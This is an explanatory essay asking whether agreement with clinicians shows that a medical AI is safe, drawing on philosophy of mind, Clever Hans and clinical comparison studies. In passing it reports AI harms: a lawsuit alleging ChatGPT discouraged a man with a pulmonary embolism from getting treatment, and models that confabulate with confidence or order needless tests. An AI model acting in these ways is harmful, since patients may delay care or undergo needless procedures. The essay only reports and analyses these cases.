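# Is agreement with expert clinicians enough evidence that a medical AI is safe?

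## What output agreement is and why it is offered as evidence of safety

Medical AI is software that uses information about a patient to give a medical judgement, such as a likely diagnosis, a choice of drug or advice on how soon to see a doctor. Older systems mostly did one narrow job, such as reading one type of scan. The current debate is about language models, the technology behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which will answer almost any medical question in ordinary prose. Developers and researchers often try to show that such a system is safe by reporting how often its answers match those of doctors. This share of matching answers is usually called output agreement, or concordance.

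There are two reasons to doubt this practice. A language model is first trained to predict text, so it might match doctors' answers without understanding disease. Agreement might also be weak evidence that people who follow the model's advice will be safe, whether or not the model understands disease.

This section uses one case to define its terms. A 58-year-old woman writes that her left calf has been sore and swollen since a long flight two days ago. She may have strained a muscle, or she may have a blood clot in a deep vein of the leg, a piece of which can travel to the lungs and kill her. She needs to see a clinician the same day, and the clinician can use an ultrasound scan to look for a clot.

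### How many people use these systems

Many people now ask chatbots questions like hers. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults for the Pew Research Center in June 2026 and report in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. These two uses are probably the riskiest of the eight, because the chatbot's answer may determine whether the person ever tells a clinician about the problem.

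Polls by KFF, a US health policy research organisation, give similar numbers. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that 32% had done so in the past year, and in June KFF (2026) found that 29% do so at least monthly. The monthly figure was 17% in 2024, according to Guskin and Schreier's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026). Worldwide counts come from the companies. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about healthcare, and Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) cites an OpenAI figure of more than 230 million a week for health and wellness questions.

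Only 5% of the chatbot health users in the Pew survey called the information unhelpful, but this doesn't measure safety. A woman with a blood clot in her calf may find advice to rest it very helpful for a day or two, even though she needs urgent treatment.

The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 physicians in early 2026, and the summary of its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) counts over 80% as current users of AI at work. The detailed results put the figure at 81%, which includes 72% who have at least one use of AI in their practice and 9% who are unsure which uses their practice offers. Much of the use is reading and paperwork. The most common use is summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, while 17% use AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

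Looking something up is hard to separate from getting help with a decision, however. Representatives of OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians, told NBC News that roughly 650,000 US doctors, almost two-thirds of the total, actively use it. beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*, which excerpts that story, also quotes a researcher studying the tool's queries who says 60% of searches are about "how to make clinical decisions". Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* relays a count of almost 27 million clinical encounters in April 2026. A survey independent of the company found a lower share of doctors a year earlier, 45% of 1,000 physicians, according to the New York Times account that Currier (2026) reproduces in *Have a Thorny Medical Question?*

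### How a language model learns to answer medical questions

The first stage of training, pretraining, consists of predicting text. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. For example, if the text is "a swollen calf after a long flight may mean a blood" and the next word is "clot", the penalty is about 1.61 for a model that gave "clot" a probability of 0.2, and about 0.22 for one that gave it 0.8. After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Nobody enters facts about veins, so the model acquires any information about clots only because it helps with prediction.

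By 2026 this is only the beginning of the process. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) surveys the stages that follow. Some developers continue pretraining on medical material; EHR-R1's developers used 3.5 million patient records. The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, often with the reasoning written out. Doctors write or check the best examples, but their time is expensive, so many developers take examples from a stronger model instead.

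In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and training makes the kinds that score well more likely. The score can come from human preference. Raters shown two replies to the woman with the sore calf would presumably favour the one that sends her for a scan today. It can also come from a simple rule when answers are checkable, as in multiple-choice exams, where only the right option earns credit. Ren and colleagues point to AlphaMed, a model in which recognisable medical reasoning emerged from rule-based rewards without any worked examples.

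The phrase "it only predicts text" is out of date as a description of how these systems learn, but the worry behind it may still hold. Most of the later training pushes the model towards answers that people wrote, preferred or marked as correct, and in medicine many of those people are doctors. High agreement with doctors is therefore unsurprising, because it is close to what the model is trained to produce. The training mostly does not score what happens to patients who take the advice. Ren and colleagues warn that success on exam-style tests does not reliably carry over to practice, and they found a pronounced gap between the two when they built a test from real hospital data.

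### Agreement, reference standards and safety

To measure agreement, an evaluator writes up the woman's story as a vignette, a short written case, and gives the same text to the model and to a doctor. If both answer "scan today", the case counts as a match. With 92 matches in 100 such cases, output agreement is 92%. (Some studies add Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the matches that chance alone would produce.)

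The reference standard is the answer that an evaluator treats as correct. For the sore calf, it could be one doctor's opinion, the majority view of a panel, the ultrasound result, or a record of whether a clot was found in the following three months. If the reference is the doctor's opinion, "accuracy" means agreement with that doctor, so a published accuracy figure may measure only agreement. Suppose the doctor and the model both say "muscle strain" and the ultrasound then finds a clot. An evaluator who uses the doctor's opinion as the reference would mark the model correct, even though the scan shows that it made the same dangerous mistake as the doctor.

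A reference also has to be independent: the people who set it must not have seen the AI's output. A doctor who reads "probably a muscle strain" on the screen before making up her own mind may go along with it. The match would then show that she deferred to the AI rather than that she reached the same diagnosis on her own.

Physicians also disagree with each other. HealthBench is an OpenAI test in which physicians judge whether a chatbot's reply meets a written criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of cases. An AI grader agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other, between 55% and 75% of the time. Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in the grades, so the disagreements did not come from a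 few harsh graders. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the case more than doubled the odds of disagreement.

Reference standards that seem more objective have the same problem to some degree. Borgohain and Mariathas cite work in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall, and 48% on borderline abnormal samples. Saying that a model "matches a doctor" therefore doesn't specify which doctor, and when the two disagree, the model is not always wrong.

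Safety, unlike agreement, is defined in terms of harm and risk. Medical device makers work to an international standard, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). MedDeviceGuide's *ISO 14971 Risk Management for Medical Devices*, a trade guide, explains its terms. Harm is physical injury or damage to people's health, property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk, so a safe device can still carry some risk. This definition is useful for a chatbot whether or not a regulator classes it as a device.

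An agreement score doesn't show how serious the errors are. Suppose two systems each score 95% by matching the doctor on 95 of 100 patients with sore calves, and the doctor was right every time. The first system sends five people with strained muscles for unnecessary scans, which takes an afternoon and costs them money. The second tells five people with clots to rest at home, an error that clinicians call undertriage. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) reports a lawsuit alleging a similar danger. In July 2026, a Florida man who had suffered a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from getting treatment and nearly killed him.

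The standard also requires far more work than a one-off test. According to ISO's summary, a manufacturer must identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them, and monitor whether the controls work for as long as the device is in use. Separate ISO guidance on machine learning leaves those requirements unchanged and adds risks to look for, including poor data management and unwanted bias. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum also expects methodical risk management in its *Good Machine Learning Practice (GMLP) for Medical Device Development* (2025). An agreement study can help with one part of this process, estimating how often the system errs.

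### Two questions that are easy to run together

Whether a system's answers can match doctors' answers without understanding is a separate question from whether a match shows that the system is safe. People arguing in public tend to treat these as one question, so critics who show that a model "doesn't really understand" wrongly take this as proof that it is dangerous, and defenders who show that it reasons well wrongly take this as proof that it is safe.

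"Understanding" here means having and using an internal model of disease that supports right answers in new situations. A system that understood the calf case would represent, in some form, that blood moves slowly in a still leg and that slow-moving blood can clot. It would then identify the same danger in a man whose leg has been in plaster for a month, even with no flight mentioned. A system without understanding might have learned only that "long flight" and "calf" tend to appear near "clot".

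A system can understand medicine and still be unsafe. Suppose the woman types only "my calf hurts, which stretches help?" A model with an excellent grasp of clots might recommend some stretches and never ask about swelling or travel. Naheed Ali, a Florida physician whom Tanatarova interviewed, expects that someone who types that they are always tired and asks which supplements help would get a list of vitamins, and perhaps no suggestion to consider thyroid problems or depression. Doctors also understand medicine, and they still hurt patients when they are tired, rushed or missing a fact.

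Advice can also be safe when its source understands nothing. A card on a pharmacy counter that reads "One calf swollen? See a doctor today." is about as safe as advice gets for that one complaint, although it leads to some needless scans. A language model with an equally narrow job, such as flagging messages that need a same-day reply while a nurse reads all the rest, might be safe for similar reasons. Its safety would come from the limits on the job and from the nurse, so the argument doesn't apply to a model used without them.

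Understanding still matters to safety because it affects how a model handles cases that nobody tested. If a model matched doctors on 500 vignettes because it has a working grasp of how clots form, there is some reason to expect a sensible answer to a new one, but there is very little if it was reacting to the word "flight". Evidence about understanding can therefore make a match stronger or weaker evidence of safety, but it can't replace measuring how often the advice leads to harm and how bad the harm is.

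### Why agreement is the usual evidence

Evaluators use agreement with clinicians mostly because it is cheaper and faster to measure than harm to patients. They can run a few hundred vignettes through a model in an afternoon and pay a handful of doctors to answer the same ones. To learn whether the advice prevented harm, they would have to recruit patients, follow them for months and count, for example, the blood clots among those the system advised to stay at home. Serious harms are rare, so the study would have to be large. An agreement study on written cases also exposes no patient to an untried system, which is an ethical advantage at an early stage. For some questions, there is also no better reference than expert judgment. No laboratory test can show how soon someone with a sore calf should see a doctor.

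Doctors already use agreement to decide how closely to supervise trainees. A trainee presents a patient and proposes a plan, and the senior doctor agrees or corrects it. After enough agreement, the senior doctor stops checking every case. Judging software the same way feels natural, and an agreement figure accompanied a pilot in Utah in which an AI system renews prescriptions.

Physicians say they want more than this before they adopt a tool. In the AMA survey, 88% rated it important that a trusted body validate a tool's safety and efficacy and keep monitoring it. When the AMA asked a smaller group of 422 what evidence they look for, half chose peer-reviewed literature, which includes many agreement studies, and 40% chose US clinical trials.

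There is also a reasonable argument for the habit. Society already accepts the risk of acting on a competent doctor's advice. If a system gives the same advice to the same patients, acting on it should lead to the same results, and the risk should be just as acceptable. This reasoning holds if the match is complete and extends to every patient who will use the system, and if patients receive the advice in the same way and act on it as they would on a doctor's. An agreement study usually shows only that the system matched doctors on most of a sample of written cases, in which someone with medical training had already picked out the facts that matter. The woman with the sore calf has to pick them out herself, and she may not think the flight worth mentioning.

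## Arguments over whether predicting text can produce medical understanding

People who doubt that a language model could understand medicine usually rely on one of four arguments from philosophy and linguistics, or on the story of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. All four arguments are older than ChatGPT, and none is about medicine. They differ on whether a machine without understanding could always answer well, which matters a great deal for safety. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block each imagine a machine that does, and deny that there is any thought behind its answers. The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors expect a machine without understanding to answer badly sooner or later.

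### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines a man doing a computer's job by hand. The man reads no Chinese and sits in a locked room. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese writing, and he follows an English rule book to choose which symbols to pass back. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call the sheets "stories" and "questions", and his replies "answers". With practice and good enough rules, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of them.

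The man does everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program, whatever the program is, can't be enough to produce understanding. He is arguing against "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes his aim as showing that digital computers can never understand language or think, but his 1980 conclusion is only that a machine can't understand solely because it runs the right program. He accepts that brains are machines and that other materials might do what brains do.

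Suppose the sheet describes a sore, swollen calf after a long flight, and the man returns symbols that mean "get a scan today". The advice is right, though he doesn't know that the symbols describe a leg. If Searle's argument is sound, no number of correct answers can prove that a model understands disease, but this doesn't imply that any of the answers are wrong. Searle stipulates that the man's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so if that speaker is a competent doctor, the patient gets the same referral from either of them.

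The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one component and the whole system (man, rule book, scratch paper and stored symbols) understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Some defenders respond that he would contain two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle finds this absurd, because the English system knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He adds that the defenders credit the Chinese system with understanding only because its answers are good, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute.

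That last complaint is fair, but Searle also assumes something he needs to prove. The man is doing the work of a processor, and nobody expected the processor to understand Chinese by itself. His ignorance doesn't settle whether the process he carries out amounts to understanding. That depends largely on how understanding is defined. If it means using a working model of disease, the systems reply looks strong, because a rule book that could answer any question about legs would need rules that track how clots form. Searle means something stricter, which includes knowing what the symbols refer to, and a system that lacked it could still give a patient good advice for years.

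### Block's machine and the problem of storage

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that converses by looking up stored replies. Its programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour, and keep those in which one side's contributions are all sensible. Each time a person types a sentence, the machine picks at random a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far, and prints the next line. Its replies are always sensible, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other, so that the brilliant play is theirs and not his.

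A medical version of Block's machine would store every possible consultation, with a good doctor's reply after each message. It would agree with that doctor 100% of the time, and patients would be fine, as with Searle's room, because they would receive the doctor's own replies. If Block is right, though, even perfect agreement on every possible question can't show that a machine is intelligent unless something is also known about how it works.

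Nobody could build this machine. Block's rough guess is that there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences. An hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which makes 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He argues that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

That answer works for Block, but it doesn't help someone who suspects that a real chatbot is just looking things up. A hundred yes-or-no facts about a patient allow about 1.3 × 10^30 combinations, and no training set covers more than a tiny fraction of them. A model that keeps answering well about patients unlike any in its training text must be doing something other than retrieving stored cases. Block accepts that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own.

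The storage problem offers less reassurance about test scores, because five hundred vignettes take up almost no space. A model could do well from memory if those cases, or close copies of them, were in its training text. It could also use something between look-up and understanding, such as a few crude rules that are easy to store and happen to work for most patients with sore calves.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, disputes his example, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If that is right, it would help medical testers, because they can examine a model's answers far more easily than its workings.

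### The octopus and the stochastic parrot

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a model can't learn meaning only by predicting text. They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between an expression and the communicative intent behind it, which is about something outside language. Understanding a sentence means working out that intent. A model that learns only by predicting text is trained only on form, and they argue that form doesn't contain enough information to recover the relation between expressions and intent, however much text is used.

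Their illustration has two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it becomes good at predicting what the second islander will say. It then cuts the cable and starts replying in that islander's place. Small talk goes well. When the first islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus gets by with "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

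Suppose she had written instead that one calf had swollen up after three days lying in her shelter, and that the second islander used to answer complaints about sore legs with "rest it". The octopus would probably say the same. On this argument, matching a doctor on routine messages is a poor guide to how a system will perform in an emergency. This claim is much more worrying than Searle's or Block's because it predicts bad advice.

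Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a 2019 model, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots in 2026 handle such questions easily. This could mean that the argument was wrong, or that current models no longer fit its premises. Bender and Koller restrict their claim to systems that learn only from predicting text. They accept that a model could learn some meaning from text paired with something else, such as photographs, or from labels showing how two sentences relate. Current medical models also learn from human ratings and checkable answers, so the strict argument doesn't cover them. It is less clear how much this extra training helps, because a model can learn from a rating that a doctor preferred "scan today" without learning from it what a clot is.

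Bender and Koller also say that their conclusion would seem to be contradicted if translation systems that learn only from untranslated text became as accurate as conventionally trained ones. They suggest that one could instead conclude that accurate translation never required understanding. Someone could likewise argue that accurate diagnosis doesn't require understanding. But then a system's lack of understanding would no longer be a reason to expect wrong answers, and it would have little to do with safety.

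Bender, Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They describe a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". They argue that people automatically look for a mind behind fluent text, and so supply much of the meaning they find in a model's output. As evidence that the models understood nothing, they cite tests of language understanding that models had passed by using accidental cues. In one example from Bender and Koller, a model's score on a test of reasoning about arguments fell to chance after researchers balanced the wording so that single words no longer gave away the answer.

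For the woman with the sore calf, the premise about readers may matter more. If a chatbot writes "this sounds like a muscle strain", she may assume that it considered a blood clot and ruled one out, but she can't tell from the sentence whether it did. Bender, Gebru and colleagues describe a similar problem with translation software. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after the software translated his "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. If their argument is sound, fluency is no evidence of thought, and readers will tend to trust fluent errors. But a wrong answer from a system with an excellent grasp of medicine would be just as easy to believe, so the risk of misplaced trust doesn't depend on whether the model lacks understanding.

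### Clever Hans

In 1904 a retired mathematics teacher named von Osten was showing his horse, Hans, in a Berlin courtyard. Hans seemed to do arithmetic, read German and know the calendar, answering mostly by tapping a hoof. A commission of thirteen men found no deliberate trickery, and many people wrongly took this to mean the horse could think.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested whether Hans could answer when nobody present knew the answer. Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* that the horse tapped out numbers on cards correctly 98% of the time if the questioner had seen the card, and 8% of the time if nobody had. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 problems right, and 29 of 31 when the two men repeated them knowing the totals.

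Tests with large blinders showed that Hans relied on seeing the questioner. He was right in 6% of the tests in which he couldn't see the questioner, and in 89% of those in which he could. Pfungst eventually spotted the cue. Without realizing it, questioners bent forward slightly after asking, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly when Hans reached the right number.

Earlier tests with smaller blinders had been misleading. In 39 of 108 trials, nobody could tell whether Hans had seen the questioner, and he got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made it look as if the horse needed no visual help.

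Something similar could happen with a medical model, because whoever writes a vignette usually knows the diagnosis. The writer might mention a flight if the patient has a blood clot, or a football match if it's a muscle strain, and the model might be responding to that choice of details. The comparison isn't exact, because long flights do raise the risk of clots, while a jerk of the head has nothing to do with addition. A closer match would be a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the right answer in test data but isn't a medical reason for it. If the correct option in a set of exam questions were usually the longest, a model could score well by picking long options.

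If medical models are like Clever Hans, they should do well when someone who knows the answer wrote the question, and badly when nobody knew it. An evaluator could check this by collecting messages that patients wrote before anyone had diagnosed them, and scoring the model's replies against later scan results. Doctors would have to answer the same messages, because real messages may be harder than vignettes. The comparison with Hans would look right if the model's accuracy fell sharply and the doctors' didn't, and it would be refuted for that task if the model held up as well as the doctors. Altering the wording of questions is an easier way to test for the same weakness. Neither outcome of the comparison with doctors would affect Searle's argument, because the man in his room never needed a hint from the questioner.

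### Why prediction might teach a model about disease

The main argument that predicting text can produce medical understanding is based on the penalty used in pretraining, which is smaller when the model gave the actual next word a higher probability. Suppose a case report describes a man whose leg has been in plaster for a month. His calf swells, and the report continues "ultrasound showed a clot". A model that has learned only that "flight", "calf" and "clot" go together might give "clot" a probability of 0.1, for a penalty of 2.30. If it represented how immobility leads to clots, it might give 0.6, for a penalty of 0.51. The same representation would help with bed rest, long operations and car journeys. Storing a separate association for each would take more room and wouldn't help with a new cause of immobility. Training reduces the penalty, so it should favour models that represent something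 about the disease.

Bender and Koller draw the opposite conclusion from similar facts. They argue that an octopus that only imitates must eventually fail, because people constantly have new things to say and it would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. Defenders can answer that a model that keeps succeeding with new messages has probably learned something more useful than pairs. The defenders' argument seems stronger, at least for new cases of common problems.

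The argument is weaker for rare problems. If one prediction in 10,000 involves something like the plaster case, the better representation lowers the average penalty by only about 0.00018, so training does little to teach the model about unusual presentations, where a mistake may be most dangerous. Medical text also contains doctors' errors. If doctors often miss clots in some group of patients, a model that predicts their notes well will predict the misses too. A shortcut that predicts the text equally well also lowers the penalty as much as real medical knowledge does. We therefore have reason to expect a system trained on medical text to form some internal model of disease, but only studies of that particular system's internals can show whether it has one.

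Defenders also point out that aircraft fly without flapping their wings, so a machine might diagnose without thinking as doctors do. Block would partly agree. He imagines Martians who behave just as people do but process information very differently, and says that calling them unintelligent would be "crude human chauvinism". He rules out one kind of mechanism, the giant look-up table, but doesn't require an intelligent machine to process information as people do. This is a good reply to the claim that a model must reason like a doctor, but it doesn't show that the model's own method of diagnosis works.

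### From "it doesn't understand" to "it is unsafe"

Medical authors disagree about whether language models understand medicine, even when they accept similar results. In *Artificial Authority*, a 2026 review from the Mayo Clinic, Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues say that the models respond fluently "without explicit understanding or intent", but also cite studies in which models perform at or near expert level in clinical reasoning. Science-Based Medicine's *New Study on AI Clinical Decision-Making*, from April 2026, grants that many models beat physicians on multiple-choice exams but says that they "cannot truly think". By contrast, a reviewer in NEJM Clinician recalls writing in 2024 that models could reason through written cases like experts. The reviewer now describes a study of more than 300 published cases in which Google's medical system AMIE included the correct diagnosis among its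 suggestions more often than unassisted physicians did.

If the sceptics are right that no current model understands medicine, it still doesn't follow that any of them is unsafe. The Chinese room and Block's machine could give safe advice without understanding it, just as the card on the pharmacy counter can. These thought experiments therefore can't show that a chatbot is dangerous, even if they show that it lacks understanding.

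To conclude that a model is unsafe because it lacks understanding, critics need to add that systems without understanding do worse on cases unlike those they learned from, and that such cases are common enough among patients for the failures to matter. This is plausible, and many critics probably have it in mind, but it is a claim about rates that someone has to measure. If u is the share of patients whose cases are unfamiliar to the model, n is the rate of dangerous errors in those cases, and f is the rate in familiar ones, the overall rate of dangerous errors is u × n + (1 − u) × f.

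Suppose 5% of cases are unfamiliar and the model makes a dangerous error in 0.1% of familiar ones. If it does no worse on unfamiliar cases, 100,000 patients will receive about 100 dangerous answers. If its error rate on unfamiliar cases is 4%, they will receive about 295, two-thirds of them going to the 5% of patients with unfamiliar problems. These numbers are invented, and no thought experiment can supply the real ones. A test made up of familiar cases can't measure the error rate on unfamiliar ones, however well the model does on it.

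Besides arguing that models lack understanding, Genovese and colleagues list ways models go wrong, including made-up medical facts, invented laboratory values and unwarranted certainty, and call them "vectors for patient harm" in settings such as the operating room. These failures are better evidence of danger than any claim about understanding, and they would be just as troubling in a system that did understand.

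Overconfidence matters most when a case is unfamiliar. A model that recognised such cases and sent them to a clinician could be fairly safe even if it couldn't solve them. According to an NEJM Clinician review of studies from 2025, models still "confabulate with confidence" when they should say that they don't know.

A case can also become unfamiliar because medicine has changed. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* explains that AI tools which look up medical articles usually rank them by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely an article's words and meanings match the question. The ranking doesn't reflect whether later research has contradicted the article. This works while the evidence is stable, but after a trial overturns a treatment, an old article recommending it may still match the question very closely. The essay cites a count by the physicians Prasad and Cifu, in which roughly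 13% of the articles making claims about medical practice in one year of the New England Journal of Medicine were reversals of this kind. This objection is more useful than a general complaint about understanding because it identifies where the tool is likely to fail. An evaluator can ask the tool about treatments that trials have overturned and count how often it still recommends them.

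## Studies that compare AI answers with clinicians' answers

Most evidence about how well medical AI performs comes from studies in which an AI and clinicians work on the same cases and experts score both. The AI now usually scores higher, often by a wide margin. How much we can infer about safety depends on who the clinicians were, what they could look up, where the correct answers came from and whether the patients were real.

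### MYCIN and the use of expert opinion

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that chose antibiotics using rules drawn largely from specialists' experience. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested it on ten patients with meningitis, an infection of the lining of the brain. Doctors often have to choose a drug for meningitis before a lab has identified the microbe, and good doctors choose differently. There was no single correct choice to compare MYCIN's against, so the team relied mainly on expert opinion.

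A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN prescribed treatment from a written summary of each case, and so did five Stanford infectious disease specialists, a research fellow, a resident (a doctor still in specialist training) and a medical student. The humans could use any reference books and take as long as they liked. The team added the treatment each patient had received, which made ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions then wrote their own prescriptions and rated each of the ten as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable. They didn't know who had written which, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

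In a blinded study by Yu and colleagues, raters judged MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time, more often than anyone else's. Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%, and a student got 30%. An earlier study of MYCIN had been hard to interpret, partly because the raters knew which advice came from the program. Yu and colleagues thought their blinded design would suit other programs too, since most areas of medicine have several acceptable approaches. Researchers still test language models in much the same way.

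The team also checked whether each prescription would have worked against the microbe that the laboratory eventually found. MYCIN's would have worked in all ten cases, including three in which it didn't get approval from a majority of the raters. The two measures ranked the humans differently. The Stanford specialist with the highest approval, 62.5%, missed a treatable infection once, while the one with the lowest, 42.5%, never did. Expert approval and success against the disease can therefore differ. This doesn't prove that the raters were wrong, because a doctor who can't yet identify the microbe should also cover other likely ones, and a prescription can work by luck. The study was also very small, and nobody treated a patient on the program's advice.

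### Language models on written cases

The best-known recent comparison is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, Science, 2026). Five of its six experiments tested o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, on written cases. Most of the physicians' scores came from earlier studies that had used the same cases.

The most quoted result is about management, or deciding what to do next for a patient. The test used five vignettes based on real patients, each with a series of questions, and 25 experts helped develop the cases and the scoring. The model's median score was 89%. Physicians with ordinary resources, such as internet search, scored 34%, and those who also had GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, scored 41%.

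On 143 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis 78% of the time and put it first 52% of the time. The model might have seen some of these published cases in training. Its accuracy was 79.8% on cases from before its training data ended and 73.5% on later ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

The result most relevant to safety was less impressive. For 18 cases, the researchers had a list of "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions a doctor should consider straight away. For the woman with the sore calf, a blood clot would be one. The model included a median of 92% of the listed conditions, which wasn't significantly better than residents or attending physicians (fully trained senior doctors). In about a quarter of the cases, it left out more than a third of the list.

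*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) found a large gap in a very different setting. The study used 507 vignettes that Kenyan nurses had written to reflect the patients they see. Fifty-one doctors, over half of them with less than a year's experience, wrote answers by hand in a workshop as if advising a nurse, usually taking 10 to 15 minutes per case. Five language models answered the same vignettes. Six family physicians with at least ten years' experience then scored the answers from 1 to 5 in eleven areas, without knowing who or what had written them.

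The doctors averaged 2.86 for following medical guidelines, and the models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72. The doctors averaged 3.16 for avoiding severe harm, and the models averaged between 4.29 and 4.68. The harm scores are predictions, because no patient received any of the advice. There was also no confirmed diagnosis to check the answers against, so the study shows only that the models came closer than junior doctors to what senior doctors consider good advice. That is still useful to know if a clinic would otherwise rely on a junior doctor. The researchers removed 231 poor or incomplete answers by doctors before drawing the sample, which probably made the doctors look better than they were.

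### Does the scoring reward long lists?

In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the Substack writer allenlimd objects to the 89% against 34% result because the scoring mostly adds points for items mentioned and rarely takes any away. One question, about a patient who is losing weight without trying, offers 19 points across 22 items and deducts none for needless tests. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, and so does checking whether the patient has enough to eat. Allenlimd also submitted the argument to Science as an online letter.

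Suppose a similar rubric for the sore calf gave one point each for an ultrasound, a blood test for clotting, a chest scan, an X-ray and a referral. A system that listed all five would get full marks, while a doctor who wrote "ultrasound today" would score one point, even though that may be all the woman needs. Needless tests can harm patients, since a biopsy hurts and a false alarm can lead to more procedures. In one of the New England Journal of Medicine cases, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, a bowel condition. The graders still rated the plan "helpful", one step below the top score.

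This is a good reason to distrust the size of the gap, but list length probably doesn't explain all of it. GPT-4 answered the same management questions from the same prompt and scored only 42%, so having no length limit wasn't enough for a chatbot to do well. According to the letter, the model's advantage was also small or absent where long lists earned less, as in six diagnostic cases where it didn't significantly outperform physicians. But in those cases the model scored about 20 percentage points higher than physicians with ordinary resources, with a confidence interval from −0.4 to 40.9, so six cases are too few to distinguish a huge advantage from none. A better check would cap every answer at the same length or subtract points for tests that a panel considers needless.

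There is some evidence that language models order many tests when nothing discourages them. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) priced every test that doctors and models ordered on a set of hard cases. The physicians spent an average of $2,963 per case, and OpenAI's o3 model spent $7,850. o3 was also far more accurate, so some of that money was presumably well spent. But a system the researchers built around o3 to weigh the cost of each test was slightly more accurate than o3 alone and spent only $2,397. A model can therefore do well without ordering every test, but a rubric that ignores needless tests doesn't reward it for ordering fewer.

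### Real emergency patients

In their sixth experiment, Brodeur and colleagues avoided much of the list problem by limiting every answer to five diagnoses. The experiment used the records of 76 real patients from a Boston hospital's emergency department. OpenAI's o1 and two attending physicians read the same notes from three stages of care: triage, when a nurse first assesses the patient; the emergency doctor's evaluation; and admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other attending physicians graded the lists without being told which came from the AI, and they could seldom tell.

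At triage, the AI's list contained the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, for 51 patients (67%), compared with 42 (55%) and 38 (50%) for the two physicians. By admission, when everyone had much more information, the AI was right for 62 patients and the better physician for 60.

According to an earlier version of the paper, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues' *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), two attending physicians determined the correct answers by reading each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and settling on a final diagnosis. They reached this diagnosis independently of the AI's output, although they also graded the lists afterwards.

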